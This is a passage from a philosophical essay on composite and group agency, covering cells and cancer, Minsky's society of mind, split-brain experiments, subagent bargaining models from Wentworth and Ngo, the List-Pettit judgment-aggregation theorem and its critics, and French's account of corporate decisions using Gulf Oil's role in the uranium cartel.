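Whether the body is a composite agent depends partly on whether its cells are agents. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, holds that all intelligence is collective, and that a person's goals and memories belong to the whole and not to its parts. This seems to lead again to an endless series of agents inside agents. *Notes on Compositional Agency* suggests a less literal reading of Levin, in which agency comes in degrees and a system's parts have slightly less of it than the whole. The series can then fade out among molecules. The same notes report a stricter test from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who counts a part as a subagent only if it responds strategically to its place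 in the wider world. A liver cell presumably fails that test, so Ngo would agree with Pettit about cells.

### When a cell leaves

Levin explains cancer by reasoning that if joining a network enlarges a cell's goals, leaving it should shrink them. A cell that has lost its electrical connections no longer shares the tissue's memory, so it treats the rest of the body as surroundings and goes back to doing what single-celled organisms do, dividing and moving wherever conditions are good. The cell is no more selfish than before, but its self has shrunk from the whole tissue to one cell.

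Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, puts a similar idea into set theory. Let Π₁, …, Πₘ be the sets of policies, or ways of behaving, that would serve each part. The collective has an identity only if the parts share at least one policy, that is, if

Π₁ ∩ Π₂ ∩ … ∩ Πₘ ≠ ∅.

Suppose one cell can survive by resting or dividing slowly, a second by resting or migrating, and a third by resting or dividing fast. All three can rest. If something prevents the third cell from resting, it can only divide fast, and no policy suits all three. The first two can still carry on together without it. Bennett is interested in cases where control from above leaves the parts too few options, and he calls the outcome cancer-like only by analogy. The formula describes what it means for a part to stop belonging to a whole, and does not show whether tumours start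 that way.

One of Levin's own examples is hard to see as single cells deserting the group. Some treatments turn the normal pigment cells of frogs into melanoma. Which animals this happens to is random, but within one animal either all the pigment cells convert or none do. Levin cites this as a decision that the cells make as a unit. The pigment cells might, however, be deserting the rest of the body together.

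### A society of simple agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known version of the idea that the mind is also made of agents. He proposed that a mind consists of a great many small processes, which he called agents, each so simple that it needs no thought.

Minsky's main example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder makes towers by switching on three others, which choose a place to start, add blocks and decide when to stop. The second of these, Add, relies on Find, Get and Put, and Get relies on Grasp and Move. Builder seems from the outside to know how to build a tower, but it only turns other agents on and off. By the definitions used for thermostats and bacteria, Grasp is probably a tool and Builder at most a simple agent, so Minsky uses "agent" more broadly than it is used elsewhere.

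Minsky also described how agents within a mind conflict. Builder has a rival, Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Both work for an agent called Play-with-Blocks, which has rivals of its own, such as Eat and Sleep. Minsky's principle of noncompromise holds that the longer an agent's subordinates conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its competitors. If the conflict between Builder and Wrecker lasts too long, Play-with-Blocks weakens, and the child loses interest in the blocks and goes to find something to eat. The book offers this as a sketch of how a mind could work, with little experimental support.

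### Two hemispheres, one or two agents

One surgical treatment for severe epilepsy creates a more literal division by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere receives visual information from the right of the point a person is looking at, mainly controls the right hand and usually produces speech. The right hemisphere receives visual information from the left of that point and mainly controls the left hand. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to only one hemisphere by flashing it briefly on one side.

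Michael Gazzaniga, who began testing split-brain patients in the 1960s, concluded that the operation leaves two separate minds in one head. Patients could typically name a picture shown on the right. When it was shown on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the object. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, and asked him to point to matching cards. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the snow and had made up a reason.

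P.S. was unusual because his right hemisphere could also spell with letter tiles. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga reported in 1977 that when they asked what job he would like, his left hand spelled "automobile race", though he said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. Although it comes from one teenager, this may be the best evidence for two agents, since the hemispheres seem to differ in what they want as well as in what they see.

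Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the two-agent reading in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. A picture appeared on the left or the right, and the patient responded with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud, which makes six combinations. The classic account predicts success in only three: the left side with the left hand, and the right side with the right hand or with speech. In all six, both patients reliably noticed that something had appeared and did well above chance at reporting its location, orientation and identity. This was also true of the trials where they felt most confident, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious perception. Yet the patients couldn't compare two pictures on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that cutting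 the corpus callosum divides perception but leaves a single conscious subject.

Gazzaniga and others have answered that the hemispheres may have been helping each other. Each has some control over the hand on its own side, and each can send the other signals through the body. In an early experiment, a patient had to name the colour of a light that only his right hemisphere could see. When he guessed wrong aloud, he frowned and shook his head, apparently because his right hemisphere had heard the mistake, and then he corrected himself. A frown conveys about one bit, which is enough to choose between two colours, but picking one picture out of eight would take three such signals. These signals therefore explain the patients' success at simple detection better than their success at identification. It's hard to rule out unusual pathways or habits with only two patients, though.

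In terms of List's conditions, Pinto and colleagues found that representational states were partly separate but the capacity for action was not. If cueing explains this, the patient is two agents who cooperate so closely that they are hard to tell from a single person. Neither reading shows that an intact brain contains two agents, just as being able to cut a flatworm into two living worms doesn't show that it was two worms before the cut.

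### How goals take turns

Even an intact person has conflicting goals, which again raises goal-switching and goal-aggregation, the two problems that *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* leaves open.

The first problem arises for an animal that needs both food and water. If it spends a share *t* of its day on food and the rest on water, and the value of each is proportional to the time spent, Nash bargaining picks the *t* that maximises *t*(1 − *t*), which is ½. The animal could achieve that split by eating all morning and drinking all afternoon, or by switching every minute. A rule that always serves the strongest need settles the timing, but badly, because after one mouthful hunger drops just below thirst, and the animal walks to the water, takes a sip and walks back. It does better if it stays with one need until the other exceeds it by some margin. Minsky's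 principle of noncompromise is another possible rule. The blog post suggests a third possibility, borrowed from a cybernetic model of organisations, in which certain parts specialise in coordinating the rest or in switching between tasks, though those parts would then need a rule themselves.

So many mechanisms could switch control between goals, though which ones people use is an empirical question. Restraint is harder to explain. In the post's example, people who want a cake and have no oven don't set fire to their house to bake one. They might if the strongest goal took control until it was satisfied, so the goals not currently in control must still influence what people do.

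### Two parts with a veto each

The simplest way to give every goal some influence is a veto. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses this to challenge a standard argument in decision theory, which holds that a system either acts as if it maximised some utility function or can be made to throw away resources. His counterexample is a committee that must agree unanimously to every change.

A later version, by Wentworth and David Lorell, has convenient numbers. David and John are sharing a pizza, and value the toppings as follows.

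| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and can occasionally swap it for another, which they do only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David does. For the same reasons, they won't swap pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

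The pair is not an expected-utility maximiser, because no utility function fits its choices among the three toppings. Treating it as indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, and between anchovy and pepperoni, would give all three equal utility, but the pair reliably swaps mushroom for pepperoni.

The pair is also safe from exploitation. Every swap it accepts raises both numbers, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it started or leave either member worse off. Its preferences have gaps but no cycles. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be exploited, because they would pay a little for each swap and keep returning to the option they started with.

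Wentworth shows that any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options, however many gaps it has, matches the behaviour of some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes. Such a committee can also represent preferences that depend on the past. In his example, someone prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. One can treat "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different states. Since nobody can move directly from one to the other, we never observe a preference between them.

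Human choices do seem to depend on the past in this way. Wentworth therefore suggests that people are closer to a committee than to a single maximiser, and expects that a complete scan of a brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating. That expectation goes well beyond the proof, because a single mechanism with gaps in its ranking would behave in exactly the same way as a committee. The proof also leaves out uncertainty, as Wentworth acknowledges.

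The committee model gives a precise but limited answer to the problem of goal-aggregation. The whole prefers one thing to another exactly when all its parts do, so it can't acquire a goal that none of them has. This might explain how a person's existing wishes combine, but not how white blood cells and neurons together form someone who wants to read a book. Levin's frog face is the better model for that, because the goal in that case depends on how the cells are connected.

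### Trading away the vetoes

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about part of this. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with gaps in its preferences does miss out on something, and that its members would do better by agreeing to close the gaps. Wentworth credits the argument to "Nate", presumably the alignment researcher Nate Soares.

Suppose David and John expect to receive a mushroom pizza with probability ¼, followed by an offer to swap it for anchovy, and an anchovy pizza with probability ¾, followed by an offer to swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they refuse either swap. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain and David would lose, because David would often have to exchange the anchovy he loves. But they could agree that John always allows the swap to anchovy, and that David allows the swap to pepperoni only if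 a die shows one or two.

| Agreement | What they end up with | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ¼ mushroom, ¾ anchovy | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their veto | ¼ anchovy, ¾ pepperoni | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| David gives way one time in three | ¾ anchovy, ¼ pepperoni | 2.75 | 1.50 |

The last agreement leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces any chance of mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer. If they roll the die when they sign, David either gives up his veto or keeps it. If he gives it up, the pair ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni can count as tied. A utility function can represent either result. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps are unstable, because the members always have a reason to remove them by contract.

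They list several weaknesses in their own argument. David and John have to hold the same beliefs about which offers will come. The two also plan ahead when they sign the contract but, oddly, ignore the future when they trade.

The pair's short-sightedness matters a good deal to Wentworth and Lorell's argument. Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows that it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. If it considers one swap at a time, it refuses the first and never gets to the second. If it compares whole plans, it can accept both, because each member prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and it doesn't have to give anchovy a permanent ranking. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a rule of this sort and derives conditions under which an agent following it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even though its preferences have gaps. Foresight can therefore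 achieve some of what a contract would. The argument is strongest where something far-sighted, such as a designer or natural selection, shapes short-sighted parts.

### Coalitions that have to hold together

A contract helps only if the parties keep it. In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who had left OpenAI, made this difficulty central to a proposal he calls coalitional agency. On this view, an agent is a coalition of subagents that both cooperate and compete, and many of the subagents are themselves coalitions. The lowest-level parts have very narrow tasks. One of Ngo's examples is a part that picks up a cup within the next second, which might score 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. Such a part is close to the blog post's idea of a simple agent.

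Ngo's target is the usual answer to what expected-utility maximisers should become when they merge. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under assumptions that look reasonable, the merged agent must maximise a weighted average of its members' utilities. Take Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If Alice receives *x* of *n* cakes and her utility has weight *w*, the average is

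*wx* + (1 − *w*)(*n* − *x*) = (1 − *w*)*n* + (2*w* − 1)*x*.

The merged agent gives Alice everything if *w* is above ½ and gives Bob everything if *w* is below ½. At exactly ½ it is indifferent between all divisions, so even a tiny bribe could make it give every cake to one of them. No weight makes it prefer an even split. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for control, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out.

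One reader objected that the example depends on utility being proportional to the number of cakes. If each extra cake is worth less than the one before, so that *x* cakes are worth √*x*, equal weights do produce an even split. And if Alice's utility is proportional, a coin toss for all the cakes is worth as much to her as half of them. Ngo accepted these points but replied that they assume an idealised bargain. Each party gains by misreporting what it wants or how much it takes to satisfy it, and a party that discovers it will get nothing has a motive to defect. The weighted average works when someone knows everyone's utilities and can enforce the result, but subagents can't count on that.

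He would replace it with incentive-compatible procedures, in which each member does best by taking part honestly. His favourite illustration is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses, although a cutter who knows the other's tastes can profit from an uneven cut. Members could also vote between two options, take charge of different kinds of decision or let a lottery choose who decides. Such rules also apply to problems that nobody foresaw when the coalition formed.

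Kulveit faults voting theories because a procedure alone has no beliefs or goals. Ngo would fix this by using a different mechanism for each part of an agent's work.

- **Beliefs** come from a prediction market in which subagents bet on what will happen. The prices serve as the coalition's beliefs.
- **Plans** go to auction. A subagent bids for the right to carry out its whole plan and collect the reward, so it has no reason to bid more than it expects to earn. This would also settle when the agent switches goals.
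- **Values** go to a vote, since no later event can show who was right about them. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which an option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

The random ballot encourages compromise. Suppose a person's hunger has 60 per cent of the votes and their tiredness has 40. Cooking dinner is worth 1 to hunger and 0 to tiredness, and going straight to bed is worth 0 to hunger and 1 to tiredness. If each votes for its favourite, hunger can expect 0.6 and tiredness 0.4. If a sandwich in bed is worth 0.8 to each, both do better when they both vote for it.

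Ngo conjectures, without proof, that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this arrangement. He calls the work vague and tentative, and concedes that it needs much more mathematical structure before it counts as a theory.

A critic of the proposal argued that coalitions of equals are unstable, because the subagents could pick a leader at random and obey it, making the whole an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replies that this wastes too much. He is right in the sandwich example, because a randomly chosen leader gives the two parts 0.6 and 0.4 on average, while the compromise gives them 0.8 each. In the cake example, Alice and Bob lose nothing on average by obeying a random leader. Rule by one part is therefore tempting mainly where there is no good compromise. But the sandwich example doesn't favour coalitions over maximisers in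 general, since a maximiser of average utility would choose the compromise too.

The same critic pointed to the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, each so specialised that it can't survive alone. They work together so well that an observer can treat the colony as one animal. The critic suggested that parts under strong selection generally become components of a machine with a single purpose. That seems a fair description of a person's healthy cells, but it fits a person's wishes less well, because wishes can conflict. Someone who wants to get up early may put the alarm clock out of reach, expecting to want more sleep when it rings.

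## A court of three judges: a group view that no member holds

A healthy cell can do little except play its part in the body. People who join a group keep their own goals and can usually leave, so it takes more to form a single agent from people than from cells, and many groups never become one. One of Pettit's examples is a generation, whose members were born around the same time and may share some memories and tastes but have no way of deciding anything together. The rescuers on the beach did decide together, but only for that one rescue.

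Moving together isn't enough either. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) follows the psychologist Michael Tomasello in contrasting people who run to the same shelter in a storm with people who hunt an antelope together. The hunters share a goal and each has a role, whereas each person running for shelter wants to stay dry. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees hunting monkeys are more like the people in the storm, because once one of them catches a monkey, each tries to get all of it.

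Once people in a crowd crush have no room to choose where to step, pushes travel from body to body, and a model of a dense fluid may predict their movement better than their goals do. Each person is still a complex agent, and most would gladly stop pushing. The crowd has at most one goal and probably none, though from above it may look like a simple agent that wants to get out.

A court differs from all of these groups because it has a procedure for turning its members' views into a decision. Legal scholars noticed in the 1980s that such procedures can go wrong by producing a group view that no member holds.

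### Two majorities with one judge in common

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses one of the scholars' examples, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct was of a kind that would breach it. The judges disagree as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Conduct in breach? | Liable? |
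|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges accept each premise, but only Judge A accepts both. Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's answers contradict each other, and no judge holds all of them.

The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the premises and deduces liability from them, but not liable if it votes only on liability. Any complete and consistent set of findings will overrule a majority on at least one question. Holding him liable overrules B and C, denying that there was a breach overrules A and C, and denying that there was a contract overrules A and B.

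Judge A agrees with the court when it votes on the premises. In another of List and Pettit's examples, no member agrees with the group. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They all think this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker denies that the danger is serious, another that the guard would be effective, and the third that the loss is bearable, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has two votes out of three, so a vote on the premises commits the group to making the sacrifice.

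### The impossibility theorem

One might hope to escape by replacing majority voting with a better rule. List and Pettit prove that no replacement will help if it meets three conditions that seem fair:

- **Universal domain.** The rule must work for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are in logical order.
- **Anonymity.** The result must stay the same if members swap views with each other, so no one's opinion carries special weight.
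- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition must depend only on which members accept that proposition, and must depend on them in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must be in logical order too. For every proposition on the agenda, the group must accept either the proposition or its negation (completeness) but never both (consistency). It must also accept anything on the agenda that follows from what it already accepts (deductive closure). By the theorem, no rule can satisfy all these requirements when two or more people judge two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

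Most of the proof can be given using this court. Exactly two judges accept each of three propositions: that the contract was valid (A and B), that the conduct was in breach (A and C), and that these are not both true (B and C). Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which two judges accept a proposition, and systematicity means that it doesn't matter which proposition they accept, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted that the premises are not both true, so completeness forces it to accept that both are true. It must then accept that the contract was valid, which is one of the three propositions it did not accept.

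Adding pairs of judges, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither, extends the proof to larger courts with an odd number of judges. If the number is even, the judges can split equally over whether the defendant is liable, and the court must then accept both verdicts or neither.

The proof does not depend on two judges out of three being a majority, so it also covers rules that require unanimity or let the minority win. It shows that every such rule fails for some pattern of views, though that pattern may be rare. Majority voting would have given a consistent result if Judge C had rejected both premises, because the majority would then have found a valid contract, no breach and no liability, as Judge B does.

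### What a group can give up

One way out, as that last example shows, is to give up universal domain. When C rejects both premises, the judges can stand in a line, A then B then C, so that on each question everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. When an odd number of people can line up like this, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, so its views are consistent if hers are. The members of a group might hope that discussion will bring them into such a line. The judges in the table can't form one, because each is outvoted on one of the three questions and all three would have to stand at an end.

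A group can also give up completeness. If it votes on *k* questions and accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support, its judgments are certain to be consistent. With three questions, that means more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. They agree on none of the questions, so the court would reach no findings. A group can instead give up anonymity by letting one member decide, either always or only when the votes conflict.

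A court that votes on the premises gives up systematicity, because it decides the contract and the breach by vote but deduces liability from the results, whatever the judges think about liability. If it votes only on liability, it gives up completeness, because it lets the defendant go without finding which premise failed.

Voting on premises also requires agreement about which propositions are the premises. The law settles that for the court, but the workers could reasonably disagree. One of them might argue that since nobody wants the sacrifice, the group should conclude that the danger isn't so serious.

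### From consistency to a group mind

The theorem is about combining judgments and doesn't mention agents. Pettit connects the two by considering groups that answer linked questions over time. In his example with List, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. A majority might refuse, each member for sensible reasons, and leave the party with a programme it can't pay for. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that professes purposes will run into this problem and have to impose consistency on its views as a group. He thinks groups that do this are subjects with intentions. In their later book *Group Agency*, which Spiegel quotes, List and Pettit write that a group agent "has to develop a mind of its own".

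List and Pettit don't think this requires any mysterious force. A group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, which means the attitudes can't change unless the contributions do. But the group's view on one question needn't depend on the members' views on the same question. In another court, Judge A might again accept both premises while B and C reject both. The opinions on liability would be the same as before, one for and two against, but a vote on the premises would now clear the defendant. The votes on the premises determine the court's finding, so we can't infer it from the judges' opinions on liability. They call the group's view autonomous in this sense, and compare the group to a person whose beliefs depend on her neurons, although we could hardly predict her behaviour from those neurons.

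This kind of autonomy is real but minimal. A spreadsheet could count the votes on the premises and deduce liability, and nobody would think it had a mind. An agent in List's sense also needs motivational states and the capacity to act on them, and the theorem concerns only judgments. It shows that a group may have to hold a view that most of its members reject, but not whether the group also pursues anything.

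### Judges who vote strategically

The philosopher Lars Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the theorem but denies that it gives groups control over their own views. He relies on a principle List and Pettit also accept: we should ascribe no more mind to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. In his view, the members can explain everything the group does, because they choose how to vote and one or more of them set the agenda. If Judge B sets it, she can have the court vote only on liability if she wants the defendant to go free, or on the premises if she cares more about upholding the contract.

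Moen cites Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that any procedure with three or more possible outcomes is open to manipulation unless one person dictates the result. Moen's example uses abstract propositions, but it also applies to the court, where the outcome depends on what B and C care about most.

| What matters most to B and C | Vote on the premises | Vote on liability alone |
|---|---|---|
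| The one premise that each accepts | Liable: both vote sincerely | Liable: both vote for liability, which commits the court to their premise |
| Whether the defendant is liable | Not liable: both vote against both premises | Not liable: both vote sincerely |

The procedure makes no difference in this table, so Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the group's judgments. But it makes no difference only because B and C care about the same kind of thing. If B cares about the verdict and C about the finding of breach, the procedure changes the outcome. A vote on the premises clears the defendant, because B and C both vote against the contract, while a vote on liability goes against him, because C sides with A. Moen can fairly reply that procedures are part of the members' social environment, so individuals responding to that environment still explain the result. But a full explanation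 then has to include how the group makes decisions as well as what its members want.

It is also hard to know what the judges want. Moen partly infers their preferences from the result, reasoning that if a vote on the premises leads to liability, B and C must have cared more about the premises. An explanation that can fit preferences to any verdict afterwards doesn't predict much. It would be more convincing with independent evidence of the judges' preferences, such as how they voted in other cases.

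Moen also describes a group that rejects something all its members believe. In a version with judges, all three think there was a valid contract, but only A thinks it was breached. B and C don't know how the others will vote on the breach, so to be safe they vote against the contract as well as the breach. The court finds that there was no contract. Someone who treated the court as an agent couldn't explain why it had missed such an obvious truth without looking at the individual judges.

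This limits what we can explain by treating groups as agents, but treating individuals as agents has a similar limit. The split-brain patient's story about the shovel makes sense only when we know what each hemisphere saw, yet nobody infers from this that he had no beliefs.

Moen answers the comparison with neurons by arguing that people are strategic agents and neurons aren't. We can explain a court by the beliefs and desires of its judges, but we can't explain a brain this way. The difference is important, but Moen's argument may apply too widely. If Richard Ngo is right that a person is a coalition of strategic subagents, the argument would make the person a fiction too. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that a whole can be real even when agents inside it explain what it does. In a companion paper, Moen goes further and denies that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict or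 explain their behaviour, though he accepts that we may be right to hold some groups responsible.

### Synchronised individuals

Spiegel objects that List and Pettit treat the usefulness of talking about group agents as evidence that such agents exist. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas much more briefly than a full account of its particles would, but they reduce to the statistics of those particles. She thinks talk of what a group wants is likewise a convenient abbreviation, and that a longer description of the individuals would in principle leave nothing out.

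The analogy doesn't obviously help her. The temperature of a gas reduces to the motion of its particles, and physicists still regard it as real. If a group's beliefs reduced to its members' beliefs and a voting rule, the reduction would explain what the group's beliefs are without showing that they don't exist.

Spiegel has a better objection to the argument from the theorem. When the majority's views conflict, List and Pettit conclude that the group has to form a view of its own. She replies that one could equally say that the attempt to form a group had failed, or relax the conditions until the members accept some result. On her account, a group consists of individuals who synchronise, meaning that they all want to belong to it and openly or tacitly accept the results of its procedure. This seems a good description of the three workers, who might well give up their pay rise because they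 accept how the group reached its decision. But to work out what the group will decide, we need to know the votes on the premises and the rule for combining them, not just that the members will accept the result.

Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, shows how an individualist can describe group action precisely. One agent successfully assists another if she ensures that the other will succeed if he tries, and he does try. In symbols, where *E* stands for bringing something about and *A* for attempting it, *i* successfully assists *j* to achieve *φ* when

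*E*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ*φ* → *φ*) ∧ *A*ⱼ*φ*.

This can be true when neither *i* nor *j* brings about *φ* alone. Under this definition, three people can lift a piano as a group if each assists the other two, and the definition doesn't refer to a group mind. But it covers only a single joint action, so the rescuers on the beach could satisfy it as well as a court could, and it doesn't determine what either group would do next.

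Spiegel also disputes that we need group agents to assign responsibility. She gives the example of Facebook, which the US Federal Trade Commission fined about five billion dollars after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected data from around 87 million Facebook users. After such a fine, uninvolved employees may lose their jobs and investors their money, while the people who made the decisions go unpunished. That is a reason to doubt that the fine was just, but it doesn't show that Facebook isn't an agent, since punishing a real agent could also be unfair to the people inside it.

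### A useful fiction or a real agent

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) had already replied to the general idea behind these criticisms. He distinguishes three versions of the claim that group agents are fictions and rejects all of them. Moen describes the versions and Pettit's replies in more detail.

On the expressive version, ascribing beliefs to a group is a figure of speech. Pettit accepts this for the bond market and the electorate, but not for groups that are organised to form and act on their own views. On the pragmatic version, the agency belongs to whoever speaks for the group. Thomas Hobbes held a similar view and thought the voice of the majority could count as the voice of all. Pettit answers that a majority can contradict itself, as it does in the court, so a group that needs to be consistent can't rely on its majority. This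 is a good answer to Hobbes's view of majorities, but it doesn't apply to a group with a dictator, because the group's views are then the dictator's.

On the theoretical version, group agents are a modelling device that social science could do without. Many scholars of international relations think this about the states they model as agents. Pettit replies, using Dennett's account of agency, that a group's agency is not fictional if treating the group as an agent reliably works. This reply won't persuade someone who accepts List's conditions, under which the radio-controlled robot is only a tool. Moen in effect regards a group as such a robot, controlled by several people who want different things.

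One way to test whether he is right is to see what happens when the judges are replaced. If the court's past findings and reasons still guide its decisions under new judges with different opinions, the views belong to the court in a way that the robot's views never belonged to the robot. If its decisions change with every appointment, "the court thinks" is shorthand for what the current judges think. Another test is to have two people predict the court's decisions in new cases, one knowing only the court's rules and past findings and the other knowing only the judges' opinions and motives. The more often the first predicts better, the less reason there is to call the court's views a fiction.

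New judges probably have their own reasons for following old decisions, such as wanting to keep their colleagues' respect. A sceptic can point to these reasons, but they don't refute List and Pettit, who already accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute. No group is an agent if an agent has to be something that its members and procedures together could never explain, but List and Pettit never claimed that any group meets that standard. Some groups may meet a weaker one, which requires only that a group keep its views and pursue its goals while its members' opinions and motives change. Each group has to be examined separately, and a panel that disbands after one case doesn't last long enough to qualify.

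## The corporation: a decision structure, a legal person or a set of contracts

A large company can keep its name, its debts and often its habits even after all its directors, managers, workers and shareholders have gradually been replaced. That makes it a better candidate than a panel of judges for a group that keeps its goals while its members change. Scholars disagree about whether a company is such a group. The philosopher Peter French thinks a company can act for reasons of its own, while the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling think "the company" is a name for a bundle of contracts between individuals.

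### How three votes become one decision

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), French argued that a company has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is the organisation chart, which sets out the posts and who reports to whom. The other is a set of rules for recognising when the actions of people in those posts count as the company's decisions. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as who must vote, and others concern policy, requiring a decision to fit the general aims and beliefs the company has already adopted.

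French's example is Gulf Oil, an American company that joined an international cartel to control the price of uranium. He imagines three executives, X, Y and Z, deciding whether to join. Before they meet, lower-ranking staff send up factual reports, contingency plans, financial estimates and legal opinions. The writers may have had private motives, but their colleagues have also worked on the papers, which dilutes those motives. When the executives vote, perhaps X wants a promotion and Y wants to please X. But Gulf's organizational chart gives these three the power to decide, so their vote is also Gulf's decision, much as a hand raised at an auction is also a bid. If joining serves an established policy, such as finding profitable markets for Gulf's minerals, then Gulf joined for that reason, even if X, Y and Z all voted for other reasons.

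The actual decision was less simple. The US magistrate Infante (1981) recounts in *General Atomic Co. v. Exxon Nuclear Co* that Gulf acted through a wholly owned Canadian subsidiary, which joined at or before a meeting in Johannesburg that began on 28 May 1972. The subsidiary's general manager attended with three Gulf officials from the United States: two from the uranium trading division and a lawyer from the division that oversaw the mines.

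The parties to the lawsuit disputed whether Gulf had a choice. Gulf claimed that Canada had compelled its subsidiary to comply. Canadian officials had started the talks among the country's producers, according to a company note cited in Stewart's *Canada's role in the international uranium cartel* (1981). Gulf also had reasons to stay out, since it already had a market for its uranium and worried about breaking antitrust law (*You could be jailed for just talking about the Great Uranium Cartel*). But Time's *Energy* reported that a Gulf lawyer's June 1972 memo discussed the possible advantages of membership and suggested that Gulf could blame the Canadian government if the cartel came to light.

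Most of this evidence concerns what Gulf stood to gain or lose, and hardly any concerns the private motives of the people involved, so French's way of describing the case fits fairly well. His policy rule is more problematic, because it would let any company escape blame by publishing a decent code of conduct. If Gulf had a written policy of obeying antitrust law, joining the cartel would go against it, and French would have to say that some employees had joined but Gulf had not intended to.

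The later conduct of Gulf's staff suggests a better test of policy. Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics, had a maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Gulf's staff stored their cartel documents in Canada. Gulf moved a market analyst from San Diego to Toronto, and his former superior testified that the purpose was to keep such documents out of the San Diego files. Gulf denied that it was preparing for lawsuits, but Infante concluded that Gulf's own conduct had helped cause its later inability to produce the documents. Several people in different offices followed this practice, so it was Gulf's policy whether or not it appeared in any manual.

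### A voice that the members follow

French explains how a decision comes to count as the company's, but assumes that people will carry it out. Pettit addresses this with his five elements of group agency. A company needs the flexibility that the rescuers on the beach lacked, and it needs its members' acquiescence. Shareholders, directors and workers each have to do their own part and accept that the others will do theirs.

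Pettit's third element is an authorised voice, which the members need in order to know their roles. He takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes. When a spokesperson says that the company intends to double its output, her statement creates that intention rather than reporting an existing one, because the members have agreed to act on what she says in the company's name.

If that voice always came from one person's will, the company might be no more than an individual with many helpers. Majority voting could make the company contradict itself, as the three judges did. So Pettit's fourth element is that the members construct the voice. Suppose a board votes to raise the dividend and to build a factory, and then votes against the loan it needs to afford both. In Pettit's straw-vote procedure, the board checks each new vote against earlier ones and, if they conflict, discusses which to reverse. Here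 it can drop the dividend increase, drop the factory or take the loan. If nobody will give way, the board has failed to form a group agent and may have to dissolve.

The fifth element is the capacity for commitment. A person who doesn't do what she said she intended can claim that she misread her own mind or that she has since changed it. Pettit thinks a company can't claim to have misread its mind, because its voice creates its intentions and doesn't report them. When it makes a pledge, it also gives up the excuse of having changed its mind. For example, a company that issues a thirty-year bond binds future directors, and lenders trust it because they expect those directors to pay. Pettit concludes that a group agent can function as a person, in Hobbes's sense of someone who speaks for themselves and answers for what they said.

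A company can announce that safety comes first while its managers reward only speed. This seems to be a problem for the view that a company's voice creates its intentions, which would mean that the company can never lie about them. Pettit can answer that the voice with authority is the one the members follow at work, whatever the press office announces. He also allows a group to have beliefs that nobody has voiced, if they are needed to explain how it behaves. Both answers lead back to Beer's maxim, because we have to look at what the members do to find out which voice they follow.

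### An artificial agent that already exists

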